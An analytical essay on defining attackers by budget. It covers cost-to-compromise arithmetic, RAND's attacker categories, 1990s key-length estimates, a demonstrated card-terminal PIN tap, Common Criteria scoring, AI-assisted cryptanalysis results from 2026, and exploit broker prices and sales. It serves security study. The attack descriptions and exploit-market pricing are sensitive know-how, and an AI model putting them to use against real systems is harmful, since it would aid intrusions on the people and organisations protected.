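# Exploit prices and attack costs as measures of an attacker's resources

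## What does it mean to define an attacker by a budget?

In computer security, a budget-defined adversary is an attacker described by how much it can spend on one operation, regardless of who it is. Most security requirements instead describe attackers by type. For example, a bank wants systems that keep out criminals, and a ministry wants systems that keep out foreign intelligence services. Either way, the requirement has to specify an attacker, because no system keeps everyone out. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the security researcher Sella Nevo said that perfect security does not exist, but that the more a defender invests, the more resources an attacker needs to get in. A natural next question is how much more, measured in money.

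### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the people who trade them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate jobs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined about 200 exploits from one private research group, which had built most of them itself. In its data, the median exploit took 22 days to build once someone had found the flaw. The fastest took one day and the slowest 955.

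A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about, or an exploit for one. Once the flaw is public it becomes an n-day, which stays useful to attackers for as long as some users have not installed the fix. According to RAND's 2017 study, the vast majority of attacks use n-days. The cost of an attack therefore depends partly on how quickly the target installs fixes, because an attacker may be able to breach a slow-patching organisation without discovering or buying anything new.

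Modern products have layers of defence, so one exploit is often not enough. An attacker may need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used together to reach a goal such as full control of a phone. The first might run code inside the phone's browser, the next break out of the compartment that confines the browser, and another take over the operating system. Some links do no harm alone, but a flaw that only leaks the layout of memory, for example, can make the next exploit work.

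People who find vulnerabilities can sell them to an exploit broker or to the product's maker. An exploit broker is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments, which want the flaw to stay secret. The maker pays a reward, called a bug bounty, for a reported vulnerability so that it can fix the flaw.

### The test

If a system is required to be "secure against criminals", the word "criminals" covers both a teenager with a downloaded tool and a gang with a payroll. If a gang does break in, the supplier can always reply that this gang was unusually good. Requiring the system to be secure against anyone spending up to some sum B lets the supplier and the customer argue about numbers instead. The cost to compromise, C, is the lowest expected cost of reaching a stated goal inside the whole organisation, by any route. The system meets the requirement if C is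 greater than B.

The goal has to be explicit, because reading one employee's mail and copying the whole customer database have different costs. In the definition, "lowest" and "by any route" mean that C is the cost of the cheapest way in, even if that is bribing a cleaner rather than attacking software. Making one route more expensive does not raise C if a cheaper one already exists.

Expected cost can mislead. Suppose the cheapest plan costs $100,000 per attempt and works one time in four. An attacker who can keep trying will spend $400,000 on average before succeeding, so C is $400,000, and the system passes a test with B set at $300,000. But $300,000 pays for three attempts, so the attacker the system was supposed to stop has a 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, chance of getting in.

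When attempts are cheap, independent and individually unlikely to work, an attacker with budget B succeeds with a probability of roughly 1 − e^(−B/C), where C is the average cost of a success. If B equals C, that probability is 63%. To keep it under 10%, C has to be about nine and a half times B. This multiple is only a rough guide, because real attempts are seldom independent. A failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something. Even so, a budget requirement needs to state a tolerable chance that an attack succeeds as well as a sum of money, and to estimate how many attackers with that sum are likely to try.

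### Cost, price, value and budget

Discussions of what attacks cost tend to confuse quantities that have little to do with one another. In an invented example, two researchers spend three months and $80,000 in wages and equipment finding a flaw in a messaging app and building a reliable exploit. A broker sells the exploit to a police agency for $400,000. The agency wants it for one investigation, and the only alternative is a surveillance operation that would cost $1.5 million, so the exploit is worth up to $1.5 million to the agency. But the agency's budget for the investigation is $1 million.

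So the production cost is $80,000, the market price $400,000, the value to the agency $1.5 million and the agency's budget $1 million. An attacker who employs two such researchers can break the app for the production cost, without having $400,000. Treating the exploit's value as the agency's budget would overstate that budget by $500,000. After buying the exploit, the agency has $600,000 left for staff, servers and other expenses. If those come to $700,000, the operation fails even though the agency could afford the exploit.

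An attacker's budget can also exceed what the exploit is worth to them. A thief who expects to make $50,000 from the exploit will not pay $400,000 for it, however rich the thief is. A budget-based requirement still counts the rich thief as a threat, because it is defined by what attackers could spend, whether or not they would find the purchase worthwhile.

Real sellers report the same gap between cost and price. Ablon and Bogart found that the buyer can often determine the price, regardless of how long the work took. One firm told them that its prices were three to five times those publicly listed by Zerodium, an exploit broker. Their 2017 RAND study also cites the roughly $1 million that the FBI reportedly paid for a technique to unlock an iPhone, a price probably raised by urgent demand. Part of the gap covers the risk that an exploit won't sell. One team in the study said that 99% of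 its exploits went to customers, while another said the share was closer to 50%. A team that sells only half of its exploits has to charge at least double its production cost per exploit to break even.

An attack's cost also depends on whether development is counted. Schneider (2007), in a textbook chapter on threats, pointed out that designing an attack can cost a very different amount from launching it. If the police agency uses its $400,000 exploit in ten investigations, it has spent $40,000 on each, and an eleventh would add almost nothing to the total. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models from theft, raised this as an objection to estimates such as "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" a way of running code through the Chrome browser. States build such capabilities once and use them many times, so each further attack costs them far less than the first.

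### Schechter's cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) gave the clearest early statement, for software, of the idea of measuring a system by what it costs to defeat. Schechter's concern was commercial. Buyers would pay for security if they could recognise it, but they had no way to compare two complex products, and vendors who competed by listing security features copied one another's lists. A usable metric would give the safer product an advantage in the market. Schechter proposed the cost to break, defined as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system.

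Schechter borrowed the approach from cryptography. Cryptographers rate a cipher by estimating what an adversary would have to spend to defeat it with the cheapest equipment on sale and the best techniques known. A defender can use the estimate to repeat the adversary's calculation of costs and benefits. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. A footnote adds that the thief must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. At ten thefts, the cost falls to $100 each, and the system no longer protects the money. This condition will often fail for software that millions of people run in identical copies.

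Schechter's cost to break covers one product and one kind of attack, the discovery and use of a vulnerability. Cost to compromise, C, covers a whole organisation, which runs many products and employs people. Analysts who estimate C have to compare all the routes through those products and people, often by drawing an attack tree, a diagram of the alternative ways to reach a goal. C may be well below the cost to break of the organisation's best product, because a convincing email to the accounts department costs less, or well above it if breaking that product is only the first of several steps. A figure for one product is therefore not enough to determine whether the organisation meets its requirement.

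The words "for anyone" cause a problem in both definitions. Taken literally, they refer to whichever attacker can carry out the attack most cheaply. For many systems that will be a state that already has a suitable exploit and would spend almost nothing more, so almost no system would pass at any interesting B. If the analyst instead assumes an attacker who starts from scratch, C is much larger, but it is no longer the cost to the best-prepared attackers. A budget therefore needs to be stated together with what the attacker already has.

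### RAND's five categories

RAND defined five "operational capacity" categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each category sets a spending limit for one operation and also specifies the attacker's people, skill, time, and starting infrastructure or access.

| Category | Budget ceiling per operation | People and time | Starting position |
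|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | $1,000 | One person with limited expertise, several days | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | $1 million | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders start with access and much less else) |
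| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | 100 people from several professions, one year | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | $1 billion | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories describe operations, although their titles sound like types of attacker. RAND offers each title only as an intuitive example, and the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. This matters most at the top of the scale, where the same countries run operations in more than one category. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which would total over $1 billion if each used the maximum budget, and they also run the handful of OC5 operations. "Secure against nation-states"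 could therefore mean secure against OC4 operations or against OC5 operations, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100.

A defender picks a category of attacker and works towards the matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is a set of measures intended to withstand attackers in that category. Experts scored how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack would be for each category, on a scale from 1 to 5, and RAND used these scores to guide its choice of measures rather than calculating C and comparing it with the ceiling. The scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that a breach becomes more likely when many operations of the same class take place, much as the arithmetic above would suggest.

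The dollar figure may add little to the definition of OC4. A hundred people working for a year on $10 million comes to $100,000 per person, which wages alone could use up, and the definition leaves unclear whether the budget includes wages. The figure fits the insiders in OC3 even less well. A senior researcher who decides to steal a model may spend almost nothing, but RAND put such insiders in the same category as million-dollar criminal groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment. In that one category, the scale follows the defender's costs more closely than the attacker's.

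Even so, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scale's five definitions and their 2024 ceilings unchanged. It extends the scale from the files that hold a trained AI model to the techniques behind such models.

### Why money, and where the figures could come from

Defining an attacker by a budget is appealing partly because money puts unlike things on one scale. A stolen password, a bribed administrator and a zero-day have no common technical measure, but each has a cost, and a defender can compare the total with the value of what it protects. A budget B of $1 million is also the same for a criminal group as for an intelligence service, so the defender doesn't have to guess which is more likely to attack, or revise the requirement when a criminal group starts to operate like an intelligence service.

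A budget is an imperfect way to define an attacker because a dollar buys more for some attackers than for others, and some need no money at all. Schneider observed that motivation can substitute for funding. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described Chinese rules that require researchers and firms with any footprint in the country to report vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them on to its offensive teams. A state with such a law receives vulnerabilities that other attackers have to find or buy. What a given sum buys can also change over time, in which case a fixed B gradually comes to describe an attacker with different capabilities.

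The numbers for the test could come from three sources. Exploit brokers' prices come from a market where attackers do buy, but they cover only one component of an attack. Bug bounty payouts are easier to observe, and Schechter thought such rewards could bound the cost to break, but the product's maker pays them, usually for a report that may or may not include a working exploit. Estimates of what a whole attack costs are direct estimates of C, but they depend on someone having thought of the cheapest route.

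## How have earlier standards rated security by what an attacker must spend?

Three older standards rated security by the resources an attack would require. Cryptographers chose key lengths to withstand attackers with stated budgets. The card company Visa could approve a payment terminal if defeating it would cost more than $25,000. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, scores attacks in points instead of money.

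### Key lengths

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker can only try keys until one works, which takes half of them on average. The cost of breaking the cipher depends on how many keys the attacker can test per dollar. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) used this reasoning to set a key length for each of several attackers, from a hobbyist to an intelligence agency.

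Their calculation starts from chip prices in late 1995. An FPGA, a chip that the buyer can program for a single task, cost $200, or about $400 mounted on a card. Each one could test 30 million keys per second, so a business with $10,000 could buy 25 mounted chips and test 750 million keys per second. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher, had a 56-bit key, so the average search covered 2⁵⁵ keys, or about 36 quadrillion. At 750 million keys per second, that search would take 48 million seconds, or 556 days.

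Richer attackers could commission custom chips, which cost $10 each and tested 200 million keys per second. However, the published search times fit a price of about $20 per chip, perhaps because mounting the chip doubled its price, as it did for the FPGA. The table gives some of the results, with search speeds calculated from these prices.

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Keys tested per second | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
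|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist ("pedestrian hacker") | $400 | One FPGA | 30 million | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 750 million | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 trillion | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 100 trillion | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 3 quadrillion | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

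Richer attackers got far more for each dollar because only they could afford to have custom chips designed. With the hardware running continuously for three years, finding each DES key cost $38 with custom chips and $5,000 with FPGAs, about 130 times as much.

Each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work, so a defender can offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's budget by adding three to four bits. Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, and they advised using the strongest encryption for everything rather than matching its strength to the value of each message.

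The key length a defender needs depends on how long the key should hold out, as well as on the attacker's budget and the price of chips. The lengths in the table imply quite different periods of protection. By the same arithmetic, a 50-bit key would hold off the hobbyist for about seven months on average, and a 75-bit key would hold off the intelligence agency for about ten weeks. The 60 bits listed for the corporate department would last nearly ten months against FPGAs but only about two days against custom chips.

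Blaze and colleagues lengthened the key to allow for cheaper hardware, but held the agency's budget fixed. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, or about 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling offsets one bit of key length, so they added 14 bits to the 75 needed against the agency and recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. By the same rule, 56-bit DES in 1975 was about as strong as a 70-bit cipher in 1995.

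A later guide, *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, dropped attackers' budgets, arguing that an organisation's attackers are hard to identify and their power is even harder to gauge. It instead assumed that DES had been secure enough for commercial use until 1982, and extrapolated from the effort needed to break DES at that time. This avoids guessing what an intelligence agency can spend, but the defender can no longer tell which attackers the key will stop.

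Both approaches measure the cost of a known attack. Blaze and colleagues assumed that no shortcut existed, but warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption" and that many would make keys at least twice as long as the report's figures. Their report also describes how two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit key in a few days at no cost, using their school's idle computers.

### Payment terminals

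A shop's card terminal has to protect the customer's PIN even though shop staff, and sometimes customers, can handle the device unobserved. A terminal could pass Visa's evaluation by meeting any one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection had to cost over $25,000 per device, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug had to be detectable, take more than ten hours, or cost over $25,000. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two widely used models that had passed, each for under $20 online, and found that neither met any of the conditions.

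Much of the hardware was well defended. One terminal, the Ingenico i3300, had switches that detected opening and a dense wire mesh that detected drilling. But it had an unprotected compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, and holes in the circuit board there led to the line carrying data between the customer's card and the terminal. A bent paperclip pushed through one of the holes could pick up this unencrypted data, including the PIN. On the other model, the Dione Xtreme, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and reached the same data with a needle. Attaching the tap took minutes with practice, and a small circuit board could record thousands of transactions. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN.

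The $25,000 figure may have been about right for an attacker who went through the mesh, but the tap was a far cheaper route that the evaluation should have caught. Drimer and colleagues traced the mistake to how designers and evaluators divided up the system. The engineers protected each component well without knowing what the rest of the system needed from it. A tap on the card line was useful because British banks had issued cards that could not encrypt the PIN, saving perhaps $1 per card on 70 million accounts. The banks also still accepted magnetic-strip cards, which a thief could forge from the intercepted data.

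The laboratories also had little reason to look hard for a cheaper attack, since manufacturers chose and paid them. APACS, the British banks' trade association, refused to name the laboratories or release their reports, so outsiders could not check which attacks the laboratories had priced. APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals could commit simpler kinds of fraud. Even if both points are true, neither raises the cost of the demonstrated attack to anywhere near $25,000.

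The researchers doubted that any compact, inexpensive terminal could meet the requirement, because a thin circuit slipped into the card slot might bypass every tamper sensor, though they had not built such a circuit. They proposed that in future evaluations the bodies that license the laboratories must pay a reward of $10,000 or $100,000 per vulnerability, depending on the level of assurance. Independent researchers would then have a reason to look for low-cost attacks, and a careless evaluation would cost the licensing body money.

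### Common Criteria attack potential

The Common Criteria describe an attacker by "attack potential", a score for what an attack requires. Evaluators add up points for five things: the time the attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product, and equipment.

In version 3.1 of the evaluators' handbook, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, an attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. Needing an expert adds 6 points, and needing the most closely guarded design information adds 11. To count as resistant to an attacker with "moderate" potential, a product must have no weakness that an attack scoring under 20 points could exploit.

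The paperclip attack would score far below that. It would get 4 points for a month spent finding the route, 3 for needing a proficient attacker rather than an expert, 0 for public information, 1 for easy access and 0 for ordinary equipment, a total of 8. An evaluator who counted the recording circuit as specialised equipment would add 4, making the total 12.

Points can reflect obstacles that money may not remove. A secret circuit diagram may be impossible to buy if the few people who hold it won't sell. A terminal that anyone can buy and take apart at home is easier to attack than one on a supervised counter, even if the tools cost the same. An attack can also take time that spending does not shorten. If a bank changes its keys every month, a six-month attack on one of those keys may be useless however much money the attacker has.

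A defender can compare $25,000 with the value of what a product protects, but cannot do the same with 20 points. Adding the scores together also fixes the relative weight of unlike things, whatever the product. An expert's skill, at 6 points, always counts for slightly less than an attack time of between one and two months, at 7. The card industry nevertheless moved toward such scores, and its later PCI PTS standard for terminals sets minimum scores for attack potential.

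Points have the same problem as Visa's figure, because an evaluator can only score an attack they have thought of. Drimer and colleagues found that the Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria name. APACS had arranged that evaluation outside the official certification scheme, so it is weak evidence about certified products, but the laboratory either missed the tap or overrated its difficulty.

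### New attacks on cryptography in 2026

People can trust a cost figure when they know the best method of attack and an attacker can buy everything the method needs. Exhaustive key search met both conditions, because the method was obvious and mainly required chips. Several cryptographic results in 2026 gave more reason to doubt such estimates.

The strain was mildest for RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Researchers measure that difficulty by factoring a published set of challenge numbers. Factoring the 829-bit RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). In September 2026 Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and 16 days later an Anthropic researcher factored a slightly larger number with the company's AI model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing factoring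 software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), according to Eisele (2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that computation would cost about $790,000. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the GPUs were otherwise idle, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. A budget would leave them out, as it would the French students' school computers.

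These records made a known method cheaper without replacing it, so the old way of estimating still works. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes them as faster engineering and estimates that RSA-2048, the size in common use, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At the same assumed price, factoring it would cost about $28 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world economy's yearly output. Still, the smaller numbers show how much the range of keys that a fixed budget can break may change. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rated RSA-260 as roughly equal to a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, one bit short of the length that Blaze and colleagues recommended in 1995 against an agency with $300 million.

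Years can also pass before anyone works out what a published attack costs to run. In September 2026, Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) discussed an attack that forges signatures under a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it. The method dates from 2007 but was first implemented in 2026. The attack took 1,380 core-years, about half the computing that RSA-250 had needed, although the key was 195 bits longer. It works only on signatures without the usual formatting, so it threatens few real systems. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reported that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of such forgeries and found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys.

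HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate for a US government standard. It failed after two years of expert review, when Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a new method of attack based on a previously unexploited symmetry in its mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. The researcher directing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

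For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. If each step costs the same under both methods, an attack that once cost $67 million would now cost $1. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to restore the intended strength, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

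Schechter's cost to break includes the cost of discovery, so a full estimate for HAWK would have had to include the cost of searching for an attack that nobody knew existed. In hindsight, the $100,000 gives some idea of that cost. It is a tenth of the limit that RAND sets for a criminal syndicate's operation. But it covers one successful search, and an attacker choosing a target beforehand would also have to count the cost of searches that find nothing. Once someone publishes the method, other attackers don't have to pay to discover it.

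Outsiders could quickly confirm that HAWK's old figure was wrong. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the attack on the weaker version and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's other main result was harder to check. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a 7-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The model took a week to find the improvement, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The full cipher has 10 rounds, and even the 7-round attack is far too expensive to carry out, so the cost of breaking AES did not change. A similar result against a full cipher could leave defenders unsure for weeks whether their cost estimate still held.

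Defenders had even less basis for estimating attack costs after 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The weaknesses "have always existed", so cost estimates that ignored them may have been too high from the start, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much. An attacker could not have bought the same search, because the models were not for sale.

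Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third party can too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A defender can make that change without knowing what an attack now costs, because an alternative based on different mathematics already exists. A payment terminal or a company network may have no such replacement.

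## What do exploit brokers pay, and what do their prices measure?

Exploit brokers do business in private, but some publish the prices they offer researchers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed price lists in early 2026, found that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, was offering $5 million to $7 million for a "zero-click" iPhone exploit chain, which takes over the phone without the owner doing anything. A listed offer is only the most that one buyer says it will pay, so it doesn't show that hacking an iPhone costs at least that much. The few sales on record mostly involve much smaller sums, often for less capable exploits.

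### How a sale works

The most detailed records of ordinary sales come from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments and bought exploits to help install it. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) reconstructs the company's dealings with exploit sellers from its email archive, which was exposed in a 2015 breach.

A sale starts with an offer that describes what the exploit does without revealing how, because a buyer who learned the flaw could use it without paying. The offer lists the product, the versions affected and whether the victim has to click on anything. The versions matter because supporting another one later can be expensive or impossible. When Hacking Team tested an Adobe Reader exploit from the broker Netragard, it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The specification did not cover that version, and the developer wanted another $30,000 to add it.

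The buyer then checks that the exploit works. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, gave Hacking Team three days to test an exploit for Flash, then a common browser plug-in. The company offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he let it test remotely and trusted it not to keep the exploit without paying. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, proposed two weeks of testing for a Windows exploit.

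An exploit loses much of its value when the product's maker fixes the flaw, so buyers usually pay in stages and stop if a patch appears. Hacking Team agreed to pay Toropov $45,000 for that first exploit, with $20,000 due at once, $15,000 a month later and $10,000 the month after. Even an agreed price is therefore a maximum. If Adobe had had a 10% chance of patching the flaw in each of the two months, Toropov's expected payment would have been $41,600 ($20,000 + 0.9 × $15,000 + 0.81 × $10,000).

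Adobe took about 17 months to patch that flaw, so the exploit cost Hacking Team roughly $2,600 per month of use. Toropov's third exploit, sold for $39,000 in April 2015, lasted less than a month, and he replaced it for free under the warranty. Without a warranty, a buyer who needs continuous access has to keep paying for replacements. Some firms have sold a steady supply of exploits. In 2011 the American company Endgame offered 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of public records.

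The price also depends on whether the seller may sell the same exploit to others. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, while Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked only 25% more for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit ($105,000 instead of $84,000). Exclusivity keeps the exploit from the buyer's rivals and makes early discovery less likely, because fewer people use it. An attacker who only needs to break in once may not need either benefit, so the non-exclusive price is usually the better guide to what the attack would cost.

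Some brokers buy exploits and resell them at an undisclosed mark-up, while others act as agents for a commission. The compilation includes commission rates from two people in the trade. Maor Shwartz reported 17% from companies and 15% from governments, and a broker known as the Grugq reported about 15%. In 2012, the Grugq arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. A 15% commission would have left the developer $212,500.

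### What brokers say they will pay

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price chart. The table shows some of the highest offers from Zerodium and two later rivals. The figures up to 2024 come mostly from the compilation, and those for early 2026 from TrendAI.

| Date | Broker | Listed offers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone chain $500,000 (temporarily $1 million); Android chain $100,000 |
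| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone chain $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click iPhone chain $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android chain up to $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click Android chain $2.5 million; iPhone chain $2 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain up to $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone exploits $5–7 million; Android up to $5 million |
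| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram chain up to $4 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone chain $5–7 million; zero-click Android chain $5 million; full chain through desktop Chrome $1.5 million; Cisco or Fortinet device $100,000 |

Crowdfense's top offers for phones had not changed by May 2026, when ForkLog's *The zero-day market* checked them.

Crowdfense's top iPhone offer in 2024 was fourteen times Zerodium's standard offer in 2015. Part of the increase probably reflects better phone security, since an attacker now needs several exploits where one might once have been enough. But ForkLog also points to richer buyers entering the market, such as Crowdfense, and competition can raise prices even if exploits are no harder to develop. The rows also do not track the price of a single product, because the specifications changed, and a chain that needs no click is worth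 more than one that needs a click.

The largest jump, a hundredfold increase, cannot reflect a change in how hard phones are to hack. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in one announcement, citing "high demand on the market". The firm's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably also paying more than their published maximums and had not updated their lists. Crowdfense did publish much higher offers the next year.

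The compilation reports that Zelenyuk cut Operation Zero's $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but it cites a TechCrunch article whose headline is about a new start-up offering $20 million for similar tools. If both reports are right, one buyer was publicly offering eight times as much as another for roughly the same product.

Publishing a maximum costs a broker nothing until someone delivers an exploit that meets every condition. A high figure can attract researchers who end up selling something less valuable, and it advertises the firm to its customers. Outsiders could still learn from the figure if they could see whether anyone accepted the offer. If researchers regularly sold iPhone chains to Crowdfense for $7 million, an attacker able to match that offer could probably get one at about that price. If nobody ever did, the chains might cost more to build, other buyers might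 pay better, or researchers might not believe the offer.

### What buyers have paid

Court cases, leaks and news reports have revealed the prices of some completed sales. The 2007 date in the table is the year the seller published an account of the sale.

| Year | Exploit | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux | US government agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone | US government contractor | $250,000 |
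| 2013 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $40,000 |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader | Hacking Team | $80,500 |
| 2015 | Flash, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $39,000 |
| 2016 | Unlocking an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 |
| 2022–25 | Eight stolen exploits | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

Bids for a single exploit can vary widely. According to the compilation, Charlie Miller, the researcher who sold the Linux exploit, had an offer of $80,000 on condition that it worked on a particular version of Linux. He settled for $50,000 without the condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. Without a public market in which to compare bids, a seller's price depended heavily on which buyers he knew.

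The records also need checking against one another, because some of the listed sales may not have happened. The compilation lists two sales from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International to Hacking Team: a Windows exploit at $95,000, bargained down from $150,000, and a pair of exploits at about $200,000. Tsyrklevich found no sign that Hacking Team had bought anything from that broker. The broker was still advertising the Windows exploit after its supposedly exclusive sale, and Hacking Team lost interest in the pair when it heard the price.

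Hacking Team may also have paid less than better-connected buyers did. VUPEN, a French exploit firm, told the company that high-quality exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to its customers for $50,000. Hacking Team suspected that VUPEN kept its best work for a competitor. The emails therefore describe in some detail the lower end of the market more than a decade ago, but they show much less about what intelligence services paid.

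Ablon and Bogart put the FBI's payment at roughly $1 million. The compilation gives a more exact figure of $900,000, citing a 2021 *Washington Post* report that named Azimuth Security as the seller. The FBI already had the phone, which had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and needed a way past the passcode. Zerodium's offer of $1.5 million in the year of the purchase was for a remote attack on an iPhone, so the difference in price does not show that the FBI got a discount. The FBI's payment also does not show the usual price of a passcode bypass, because the FBI needed it urgently.

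Peter Williams was a general manager at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the United States and its closest allies. He stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to the broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, an average of $162,500 each. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and in February 2026 SecurityWeek reported that the US government had imposed sanctions on Operation Zero.

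Operation Zero's $20 million offer is more than 120 times that average. The compilation overstates the importance of this gap by calling it the most important data point in modern exploit pricing. The offer was for a complete phone chain, and the published accounts do not show whether any of the eight exploits was one.

The exploits were also stolen, which gave Williams reason to accept a price that a legitimate developer would have refused. He had no development costs to recover, could not openly invite rival bids, and could not credibly promise exclusivity, since Trenchant's own customers might already have the same exploits.

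The sale is still relevant to the cost of an attack, because cost to compromise means the cost of the cheapest route, and buying a stolen exploit can be cheaper than developing one. But an attacker cannot count on finding a seller like Williams when they need one, so other buyers should not expect to get the same $162,500 price.

### Flaws, components, chains and targets

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability is worth whatever payoff someone can expect from using it, and has no intrinsic price. The payoff depends on how much work remains between the purchase and a successful attack. Prices that seem contradictory are often for products at different stages of that work.

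A flaw sold without a working exploit leaves the buyer the most work. Hacking Team paid Rosario Valotta, an Italian researcher, €3,500 a month to find inputs that made browsers crash. A crash can be a sign of an exploitable flaw, but most of those he found yielded nothing useful. The same flaw can also be worth more to one firm than to another. Hacking Team spent months trying and failing to turn one Firefox crash into a working exploit, but VUPEN later used the underlying flaw to win a hacking competition.

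A component is a working exploit that performs one step of an attack, sometimes a small one. A researcher working for Hacking Team was quoted 20,000 Singapore dollars, about $15,000, for a flaw that leaked the layout of memory. Exploits for privilege escalation, which turn limited access to a computer into full control, cost more. One from Netragard that also escaped the sandboxes that isolate browsers and document readers sold for about $90,000 to $120,000 without exclusivity. The Singaporean firm COSEINC wanted about $360,000, which Tsyrklevich calls exorbitant, for another Windows exploit that only raised a program's privileges within Internet Explorer.

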